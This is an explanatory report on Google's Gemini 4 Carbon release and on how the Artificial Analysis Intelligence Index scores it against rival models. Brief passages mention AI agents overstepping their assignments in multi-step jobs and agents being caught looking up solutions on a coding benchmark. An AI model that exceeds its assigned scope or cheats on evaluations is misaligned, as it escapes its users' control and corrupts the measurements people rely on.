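# Gemini 4 Carbon: its release, its first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its restricted launch

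## What did Google release on 28 October 2026?

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on Wednesday, 28 October 2026. It is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to continue whatever a user gives it, which lets it answer questions, write software or work through a long assignment. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, builds the Gemini models. Its main rivals are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and all three companies had at least one on the market that autumn.

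### The announcement and its claims

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president at Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, announced the model in a blog post, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). The post's one-line summary describes Carbon as Google's "strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". A long-horizon task takes an AI system hours or days and many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones.

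That line makes two comparisons. "Strongest" compares Carbon only with Google's other models, and Google's figures support this. In the table of benchmark results (scores on fixed sets of test tasks) on Google DeepMind's Gemini page, Carbon beats Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous frontier model, on 15 of the 16 benchmarks that have a score for both. "State-of-the-art" is a bolder claim, since it means better than every other company's models too. Two weeks later, Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) used a milder phrase for the same two fields, "frontier performance", which means only among the best. The change may just be a copywriter's choice.

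Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, posted on X the same day, "I did say we'd be releasing our models periodically" (The Express Tribune, *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). "Periodically" is a pun on the periodic table, because Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Pichai was also boasting about speed, as Argon had come out only two weeks before. Google credited the pace to its researchers and its AI models "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". Press accounts of the post contain no figure for how much of the work the models did.

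*Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon* (Li, 2026) reports that Google claimed "significant gains" in coding, agentic tasks and cybersecurity defence. Google also said it had used feedback on Argon to make Carbon better at building complete websites, doing scientific tasks and understanding images and other non-text content. Google's own teams had seen the model work for days on engineering jobs such as finding and fixing subtle bugs in large codebases. In internal tests, according to The Express Tribune, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. In multi-step jobs, it overstepped its assignment 26% less and fell short of it 29% less. Carbon took first place, with 59 points, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models and publishes comparisons of their abilities and prices.

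These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Artificial Analysis, an outside party, published the index score. Google ran the cybersecurity tests itself, though outsiders had designed them. The multi-day runs and the figures on unsupported claims come from internal Google measurements that nobody else can repeat. Google's Chrome team also found that Carbon was more than ten times better at writing high-quality security fixes than another lab's large frontier model. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, Google did not name the lab. The comparison is close to unusable because the other model is unknown and the test is unpublished.

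### Carbon and Argon

Carbon, the second frontier model of the Gemini 4 generation, is more capable than Argon at the same price per unit of text. In Google's table, its largest gains in percentage points are in exploiting software flaws, following chains of links through very long documents, and doing scientific work at a command line. Carbon scores lower than Argon on only one benchmark, the mathematics test RiemannBench, with 72.0% to Argon's 76.0%. The element names don't indicate rank, since argon is the heavier atom. A later copy of Google DeepMind's Gemini page adds Neon and Hydrogen to the family.

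Google does not appear to have disclosed any differences in size or training that would explain why Carbon is better. Neither its Gemini page nor the press accounts of the launch post give a parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network, the usual measure of a model's size) or describe the training data or method. Carbon might be a larger network, the same network with more training, or something else. The two-week gap doesn't settle it, because a company can train two models side by side and finish them at different times. The equal price doesn't settle it either, because Google sets its prices as it likes.

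### How to read a score

A benchmark gives different models the same tasks and marks them in the same way. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, but some use other units. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. Carbon finished with $16,484 and Argon with $13,718. WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for websites that AI models build, uses a rating like those of chess players. Carbon's rating there was 1769, 89 points above Argon's, which put it in fourth place, according to *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。現在は一部のサイバー防御担当者向け* (2026), from the Japanese technology site HelenTech.

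Many of the newer benchmarks test agents. A language model like Carbon produces only text, so it can't run a program or open a web page on its own. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The software that supplies those tools is called the harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and sends back the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This loop continues until the task is complete or the budget runs out.

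Google's harness for programmers is Antigravity CLI, and Anthropic's is Claude Code. The same model can score differently in different harnesses because they differ in the tools they offer, how they shorten a long history and how they handle errors. Google's table lists Carbon at 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a command line, and attributes the measurement to Artificial Analysis. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 64% for Carbon in Antigravity CLI. The gap could come from a difference in harness or from ordinary variation between runs.

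Finally, a score depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Typical settings are low, high and max. More effort usually produces better answers, and it costs more whenever it makes the model write more. Each company picks its own labels, so Google's "high" may not match another company's. Artificial Analysis reported Carbon's score at high, and those of its closest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at max. An agent's score therefore applies to a combination of model, effort setting and software, such as "Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in Antigravity CLI", though headlines tend to name only the model.

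### Specification and price

According to Artificial Analysis, Carbon accepts text, images, video and speech, and returns text. Its context window, the amount of material it can take in at one time, is 1 million tokens. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the window holds roughly 750,000 words.

Google charges by the token, with separate rates for what goes in and what comes out. It halved both rates for the launch.

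| Price per million tokens | At launch | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output | $10.00 | $20.00 |

Cached input is text that the model has already processed in an earlier request. Google can reuse the stored work, so it discounts this text by 95%. The discount hardly matters for a single question, but it greatly affects the total cost of an agent's job, as an invented but realistic example shows.

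Suppose a programmer sets Carbon to look for a bug in a large program. The harness first sends 100,000 tokens of instructions and code, and the agent then takes 400 steps. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the tool returns another 1,000. The model retains nothing between steps except the text in its context window, so the harness has to send the entire history every time. The input grows from 100,000 tokens at the first step to 102,000 at the second and 898,000 at the last. It averages 499,000 tokens per step, which comes to 199.6 million over the 400 steps, and all but 898,000 of those are repeats.

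| At standard prices | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 898,000 | $3.59 |
| Cached input | 198,702,000 | $39.74 |
| Output | 400,000 | $8.00 |
| Total | 200,000,000 | $51.33 |

At launch prices the same run would cost about $25.67. At standard prices it would cost $806.40 without the discount for cached text, nearly sixteen times as much as with it. A real run would cost somewhat more than $51, because providers keep cached text for a limited time and would charge the full rate for some of the repeats.

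Because each step rereads all the steps before it, a run twice as long costs more than twice as much. A long-horizon run also can't continue this way for days, because the context window fills up. At 2,000 tokens a step, the window in the example is full after about 450 steps, and the harness must then cut or summarise the history before the agent can continue. Ten consecutive stretches of the size in the table would cost about $513.

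Measured costs show the same pattern on a smaller scale. At standard prices, Artificial Analysis paid an average of $7.76 for Carbon to do each task in its Intelligence Index, and the model wrote an average of 123,000 tokens per task. At $20 per million tokens, that output cost $2.46, just under a third of the total. Most of the remaining $5.30 must have gone on input. Anyone who compares models only by output price, which press reports tend to emphasize, will misjudge what an agent costs to run.

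### What "released" meant

In the week of 28 October, Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to a small group of cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems from attack. They got it through Google's Fairwind Program, which gives selected organisations early access to its models (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). Most other people could judge the model only from other people's figures until 10 November, when Google opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

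Google also left out several details that buyers and researchers usually look for. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, records that the launch post gave no model identifier (the exact name a programmer needs to call the model from other software) and no knowledge cutoff (the date at which the model's training data ends). Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" without naming a day. It also set no end date for the half-price offer, so a company could not tell when the cost of running its agents would rise from $25 to $51 a job.

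The larger gap is in safety documentation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is long and has chapters on severe risks and external testing. A similar report for Carbon is hard to find and may not exist. The safety section of Google DeepMind's Gemini page described only Argon's safeguards, even after Carbon appeared in the first column of the benchmark table above it.

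## How is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index calculated?

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on nine benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis revises the set of benchmarks every few months, and Carbon scored 59 on version 5.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) published that version on 27 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 58. Carbon took first place the next day, when Google announced it.

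### The formula and the weights

Artificial Analysis first turns each benchmark result into a number from 0 to 1, which for most benchmarks is the share of tasks the model got right. It then multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)

Each *s* is a result, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The sum has ten terms for nine benchmarks because AA-Omniscience supplies two results. A benchmark with a weight of 15% can contribute at most 15 points, and a gain of 10 percentage points on it raises the index by 1.5. Artificial Analysis gives these weights in its methodology:

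| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Runs of each | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | No |
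| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | 3,000 | 1 | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | No |

Where a model does each task several times, Artificial Analysis averages the runs. A terminal task that a model solves once in three tries counts as a third of a success. This average is a fair measure of a typical attempt but a poor one of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants of a question.

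Weighting the four categories equally, at 25% each, is a judgment, since no fact makes science exactly as important as coding. Artificial Analysis has changed the weights more than once. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted them towards agentic tasks, which got 34%, while general knowledge got 18%. By September both stood at 30%, with coding and science at 20% each. Such changes can determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Suppose two models are equal except that one scores 70 in coding and 50 in science, and the other scores the reverse. They tie under the current weights, but with coding at 30% and science at 20%, the better coder would lead by 2 points.

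A benchmark's influence also depends on how far apart the models score on it. When version 5.0 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26 points higher on the index than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The two scored 59% and 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 15% of the weight. That difference accounted for 6.9 index points, more than a quarter of the gap.

### Knowledge work

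AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' own test of long office assignments. It has four fictional projects, each lasting several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. For each task, the agent gets a brief and source files such as Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and emails. The agent works offline for up to 500 turns and submits finished files, such as a presentation or memo. It starts each task without its earlier submissions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can keep track of a project from memory over several weeks.

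According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the grading has three parts. A rubric lists pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent used the correct evidence and reached the right conclusion. Judges also compare the submission with another model's, once for the quality of the analysis and once for how professional it looks. Artificial Analysis combines all three into an Elo rating, a chess-style score that rises when a model beats others. The scale is set so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 1000.

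An Elo rating is not a percentage, so it needs converting before it can enter the average. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a rating of 1609 at launch:

(1609 − 500) / 2000 = 0.55

At a weight of 15%, that adds 8.3 points to the index. The numbers 500 and 2,000 are arbitrary, but they affect the result. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points on this scale and would add 1.5 on a scale half as wide.

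Elo ratings also change because each new model brings new comparisons. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for a model when it adds that model, but the published rating keeps changing. Sebastian Raschka, who lists index scores in an online gallery of model designs, warns that because of this difference and rounding, nobody can calculate a model's official score exactly from its published component scores.

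The judges in AA-Briefcase are AI models. A panel of one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handles the rubric checks, and a newer panel from the same three companies handles the comparisons. One judge from the panel decides each verdict. Using models from different companies should reduce any tendency to favour a judge's own model family, but it can't remove preferences that all the judges share. Some judges are much weaker than the models they grade. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which sits on the rubric panel, scored 30 on the September index, compared with 53 for Argon.

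This is probably tolerable for the rubric, since checking a memo against a list is easier than writing the memo. The comparisons leave more room for taste, and they strongly affect the combined rating. In September, Argon passed 65% of the rubric checks, the highest share recorded at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its combined rating was only 1494 because the judges rated its presentation at 1308. Someone who wants correct numbers and will do the formatting later might have ranked it higher.

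AI models grade at least part of the work on five of the nine benchmarks, and those five carry 60% of the index's weight. A single OpenAI model does this grading on all of them except AA-Briefcase. Changing the grader can change the scores. In an August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several graders and adopted a newer version of one benchmark. Scores rose slightly, but the ranking stayed much the same.

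AutomationBench-AA uses a program instead of an AI judge to score agents. It is based on a benchmark from Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting business apps. The agent gets up to 50 turns to complete an office task across simulated versions of products like Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The program then checks the state of the apps against objectives, which are results the agent had to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that held at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that completes four of five objectives gets 0.8 for the task, but if it breaks a single guardrail it gets 0.

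Because this benchmark gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% in September even though Artificial Analysis found that it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the workflows.

GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, gives no partial credit. In each of its 100 tasks, the model reads long professional documents (4,592 pages across the whole set) and answers one question about them in a single reply, without tools. Surge AI's experts wrote 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and an answer earns a point only if it meets all the criteria for its task. Scores therefore look low, but a score of 33% doesn't mean that two thirds of the content was wrong. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would pass only about a third of the tasks, roughly the best model's score in late October. This is only a rough guide, because criteria for the same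 document are surely related.

### Coding

In FrontierCode 2.0, an agent has to change the code of a real open-source project. The grade depends on whether a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, would accept the change. Older coding benchmarks mostly used only automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to their projects. Many that passed the tests were still not good enough to accept.

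Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, made FrontierCode with such maintainers. More than 20 of them worked on the original version, spending about 40 hours per task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. They wrote rubrics that cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's conventions, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes. A change scores 0 if it fails any check marked as blocking or if a scanner catches the agent looking up the solution. Other changes get a weighted score across the rubric. Hidden tests check part of the rubric, and GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, judges the rest. The top score when version 5.0 came out was 46%.

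Terminal-Bench 4.0 is simpler to score. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a small isolated computer environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. The agent uses the command line to do tasks such as repairing a server or training a model, and succeeds only if every test passes.

Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same plain harness, mini-swe-agent, which never shortens the agent's history, and stops the agent after 500 steps. Using one harness makes the comparison between models cleaner, but programmers mostly use a company's own harness. Artificial Analysis tests models in those harnesses for a separate Coding Agent Index, and the 64% it reported for Carbon in Antigravity CLI is from that index.

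### Science

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same method to research. Scientists contributed workflows from their own work, and other experts reviewed them. The agent gets up to 1,000 steps and must pass every test. The current release, 0.1, has 70 tasks: 19 from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the earth sciences. The index gives this first release as much weight as any other benchmark, which is a bold choice for so few tasks, though there may be few better tests of this kind of work.

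CritPt v2 consists of research-level physics problems. The model can run Python offline and has at most 50 turns to submit a number, a formula or a piece of code. A server run by CritPt's developers marks the submission against private answers. The full set has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in five out of five attempts, because those problems can't be used to tell leading models apart.

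The remaining 40 problems exaggerate differences between models by design. A model that solves the 30 easy problems and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the 40 alone. Each of the 40 is worth a quarter of an index point.

### General knowledge

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows and whether it admits what it doesn't know. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. GPT-5.6 Luna, another small OpenAI model, marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

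Hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions the model did not get right

A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. It means that in half of the cases where the model had no correct answer to give, it gave a wrong one instead of declining. Carbon had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. It missed 42% of the questions, and 11% of those is 4.6% of the total. The benchmark's own headline score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

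58 − (0.11 × 42) = 53.4

Artificial Analysis published 54, and rounding in the inputs accounts for the difference.

The Intelligence Index uses accuracy, weighted at 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, instead of that headline score. Carbon earned 5.8 points for the first and 4.5 for the second. A model that declined every question would earn 5 index points, because its hallucination rate would be zero. A model that cuts its hallucination rate from 50% to 10% gains 2 index points, as much as it would get for answering another 600 questions correctly at an unchanged hallucination rate. Whether caution deserves that much credit depends on the user, but for a law firm it probably does.

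HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built because models were getting nearly everything right on existing tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists competing for a $500,000 prize pool wrote the original exam's 2,500 questions, which need graduate-level or very specialised knowledge. Half of the Diamond questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The model answers without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna checks its final answer against a fixed key, so scores depend much less on how the judge model interprets an answer than they do in AA-Briefcase.

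Of these questions, 272 include an image. A model that can't take images gets only the text and still has to answer all 1,000. The rest of the index mainly tests English text. Artificial Analysis measures performance in 16 languages in a separate Multilingual Index and has separate tests for speech. A company in Jakarta that wants a model for Indonesian customer calls can learn little from Carbon's score of 59. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its methodology that the index "has limitations and may not apply directly to every use case". It also says it is confident that no other metric is a more useful overall comparison of language models, but it offers no evidence for that.

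### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Version 5.0 replaced much of version 4.3, which dated from September. It added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, each with a weight of 15%. To make room, Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf and removed GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations, 10%), SciCode (scientific programming, 10%) and AA-LCR (long documents, 5%). It also revised AA-Omniscience, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with the Diamond version and reduced CritPt to its hard problems. Unchanged benchmarks make up only 35% of the weight in version 5.0.

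The other large change was to give more weight to benchmarks with private tasks or held-out answers. Their share of the index rose from 20% in the summer to 40% and then 45% in September, and to 60% in version 5.0. When it started this shift, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that private tests make it harder for AI companies to game the index. A company can train its model on published questions, either deliberately or because they appear in text from the web, and the score then reflects memory more than ability.

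Outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes. They can see only the sample sets that Artificial Analysis publishes for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, two benchmarks that it built itself and that together make up 30% of the index. The private questions also aren't completely secret, since testing a model on its maker's servers means sending the questions there. Keeping them private still seems right on balance for a ranking that companies quote in their marketing.

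Because of these changes, scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. On version 5.0, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57, so the change of tests turned a tie into a 7-point gap. Carbon's score of 59 is 9 points above Argon's on the same version, but only 6 points above Argon's September score.

Older scores are even more misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored 59 at the start of September, the same as Carbon eight weeks later. By the end of September, after two revisions to the index, Flash's score was about 41. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 was released in January.

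Small revisions to the index can matter when the leading models are a point apart. In November, Artificial Analysis issued version 5.0.1, for which it regraded every model on CritPt. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon, a later Google model, a score of 61, 1 point ahead of Carbon. That implies a score of about 60 for Carbon, compared with 59 at launch. The regrading may have raised Carbon's score, or the difference may only be rounding.

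## Does a one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 mean Carbon is better?

A one-point lead does not by itself mean Carbon is better. It is within the index's likely sampling error, and a small change in how much the formula rewards caution would put Claude Opus 5.5 in front. The case for Carbon is stronger on price, because it reached about the same score for 23% less money.

On launch day Carbon scored 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (58), GPT-6 Astra (57) and Argon (50). Artificial Analysis rounds these scores to whole numbers, so Carbon's unrounded lead over Opus 5.5 could have been between almost 0 and almost 2 points. The 9-point gap between Carbon and Argon is much too large for rounding or luck to explain.

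### Where the point came from

Carbon scored highest on four of the nine benchmarks: HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA. A day earlier, Artificial Analysis had ranked Opus 5.5 first on three of them. Carbon overtook it on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, which left Opus 5.5 first only on FrontierCode 2.0. But the number of first places is a poor measure of overall strength because it ignores how much a model wins or loses by on each test.

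It is more useful to multiply the difference on each benchmark by that benchmark's weight. Exact scores for both models are available for three benchmarks, including two that Artificial Analysis ran and whose scores Google DeepMind printed in its table. The last column below is calculated from those scores and weights and was not published by Artificial Analysis.

| Part of the index | Weight | Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Effect on Carbon's lead |
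|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 58% | about 65% | −0.73 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 89% | 50% | +1.95 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 64.8% | 59.0% | +0.87 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 65.2% | 59.6% | +0.56 |
| The other six benchmarks | 60% | | | about −1.65 |
| Whole index | 100% | 59 | 58 | +1 |

The figure for the other six benchmarks is the remainder needed to bring the total to 1, so it could be off by a point either way. Carbon came first on two of those six, HLE-Diamond and AutomationBench-AA, so it must have lost more than 1.65 points on the other four combined (AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt and GDP.pdf). The one-point lead is the net result of several larger wins and losses.

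Office work was one of Carbon's weaker areas, although it had improved a lot. Its AA-Briefcase rating of 1609 was 126 points above Argon's, mostly because the judges rated its presentation 293 points higher, at 1598. Carbon was still 203 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic ranks below Opus. On the index's scale, a gap of 203 Elo points equals 1.5 index points, more than Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5.

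The index can be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46 on the index, 13 points below Carbon, but it beat Carbon on AA-Briefcase, with a rating of 1678, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. For someone choosing a model to write memos and repair servers, those two results are more useful than the overall ranking.

### What declining to answer was worth

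The largest item in the table is Carbon's credit for not hallucinating. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5.5 still knew more. Its accuracy follows from its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 48. If *a* is accuracy, half of the remaining 1 − *a* were wrong:

a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.48, so a = 0.653

Opus 5.5 therefore answered about 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for Carbon. Carbon lost 0.73 index points on knowledge and gained 1.95 on caution, for a net gain of about 1.2. If AA-Omniscience were removed and the other eight benchmarks were scaled up to replace it, Opus 5.5 would lead by about a quarter of a point, which is practically a tie.

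The ranking also depends on how Artificial Analysis divides AA-Omniscience's 15% weight between accuracy and caution. If all 15% went to accuracy, Carbon would earn 8.7 points from the benchmark and Opus 5.5 would earn 9.8, so Carbon's 1.2-point advantage there would become a 1.1-point deficit. That 2.3-point shift would put Opus 5.5 ahead on the whole index by about 1.3 points. Opus 5.5 would lead even if Carbon's lead before rounding had been almost 2 points. Moving just over 2 of caution's 5 percentage points to accuracy would produce a tie.

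None of this makes the credit for caution wrong. Here is what the two models would do with 1,000 questions like these:

| Per 1,000 questions | Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 580 | 653 |
| Wrong | 46 | 173 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 374 | 174 |

Opus 5.5 gives 73 more right answers than Carbon and 127 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. It would suit a pub quiz team that loses nothing by guessing wrong, while Carbon would suit a pharmacist checking doses. The benchmark also gives models no tools. In ordinary use, a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can often search the web, so declining to answer may be less of a drawback than it is on the benchmark.

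However, the hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of caution. In early December, LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the third-lowest rate of any model, 8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

The hallucination rate can also penalise a model for knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, led the benchmark with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 missed only 21% of the questions, so wrong answers made up more than half of its misses. Its hallucination rate is therefore probably higher than that of Opus 5.5, which makes it look less cautious even though it made fewer errors.

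Carbon is less cautious than its predecessor, Argon, which had a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%. Carbon's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, but its rate is nearly three times as high. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was also 4%, the lowest on the list. More reasoning apparently makes Carbon more willing to commit to an answer, including some wrong ones.

### How much could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks someone might have set. Another 70 science tasks from the same experts would have produced somewhat different scores, even from the same models. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a benchmark with *n* independent tasks and a score of *p*, it is

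√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Multiplying by the benchmark's weight converts this to index points. Four benchmarks with between 40 and 132 tasks make up half of the index and cause most of the error. These are the results for Opus 5.5, which has published scores on all four:

| Benchmark | Score | Tasks | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error, index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59.0% | 70 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
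| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 40 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 132 | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.6% | 66 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 1.5 index points. AA-Briefcase would add some error, but its Elo ratings don't fit this formula. The other four benchmarks add very little, because they have many questions or little weight.

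The estimate is somewhat high because it assumes that a model either always or never solves a given task, so repeat runs add no information. If every repeat were as informative as a new task, the combined error would be 0.8 points. The true error is between these two figures.

The standard error of the difference between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is smaller than 2.1 points, the figure for two models with unrelated errors of 1.5 points each. Carbon and Opus 5.5 did the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them mostly unchanged.

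Suppose two models try the same 70 tasks once each. Both solve 36 and both fail 20. The first model alone solves 9 and the second alone solves 5. Their scores are 64.3% and 58.6%, close to the real ones for Carbon and Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the two models had done separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 8.2 percentage points. Because they did the same tasks, it is 5.3. The 56 tasks on which they had the same result don't help show which is better. If a fair coin decided each of the other 14, the first model would win nine or more about one time in five.

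How far the error shrinks across the whole index depends on how often the two models fail the same tasks. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, and at 0.75 it is about 1. Carbon's one-point lead is therefore between two thirds of a standard error and one standard error. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real, which here would take a lead of 2 to 3 points. Someone with no other information could reasonably put the odds at perhaps 3 or 4 to 1 that Carbon is the better model on tasks of this kind.

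Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes confidence intervals for GDPval-AA, a benchmark that is no longer in the index, but the company does not appear to have published an interval for the index itself. It could calculate a good one because it has both models' results on each task, while outsiders can only guess how strongly those results are correlated.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, the percentages correspond to 136 successes for Carbon and 124 for Opus 5.5, out of 210 attempts each. Fourteen attempts are worth one index point, so if Carbon had failed 14 more, the two models would have been level on the index.

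Revisions to the index are another source of error besides sampling. In the August update from Artificial Analysis (2026), most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, even though the models themselves had not changed. A revision that affects two models slightly differently can easily change the gap between them by as much as Carbon's lead.

Version 5.0.1, which regraded CritPt in November, left Carbon one point ahead of Opus 5.5. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Google*, a comparison of the models available on Google's platforms, gave Carbon 60 and Opus 5.5 59, each up a point, while Argon stayed at 50. Gaining a full point would take four more solved problems on CritPt, but a much smaller gain could change a rounded score. By early December the index had reached version 5.0.2.

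### Effort and cost

The headline comparison is between Carbon at high effort and Opus 5.5 at max. This is fairer than it looks, because Artificial Analysis lists only low, medium and high settings for Carbon, so each model seems to have run at its top setting. The cost of each score matters more than the difference in settings.

| Model and effort setting | Index v5.0 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
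| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | $7.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |

Carbon wrote 123,000 tokens per task and Opus 5.5 wrote 173,000, which explains part of the saving. The table uses standard prices. At those prices, GPT-6 Astra is about a fifth cheaper than Carbon, and it scores 2 points lower. At Google's half-price launch rates, a task with Carbon cost about $3.88, less than with Astra.

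GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4 points below Carbon at about a sixth of the cost. For a company with thousands of routine jobs, Sol is probably the sensible first choice, with Carbon or Opus 5.5 kept for the jobs Sol fails.

Lowering Carbon's effort setting hardly reduces its cost. In late November, Carbon scored 58 at medium effort for $6.59 a task, and 54 at low effort for $7.19. Perhaps a model that thinks less at each step needs more steps, and each step adds the cost of rereading the agent's history. By contrast, Opus 5.5's low setting cuts its cost by 90%, but its score falls from 58 to 35.

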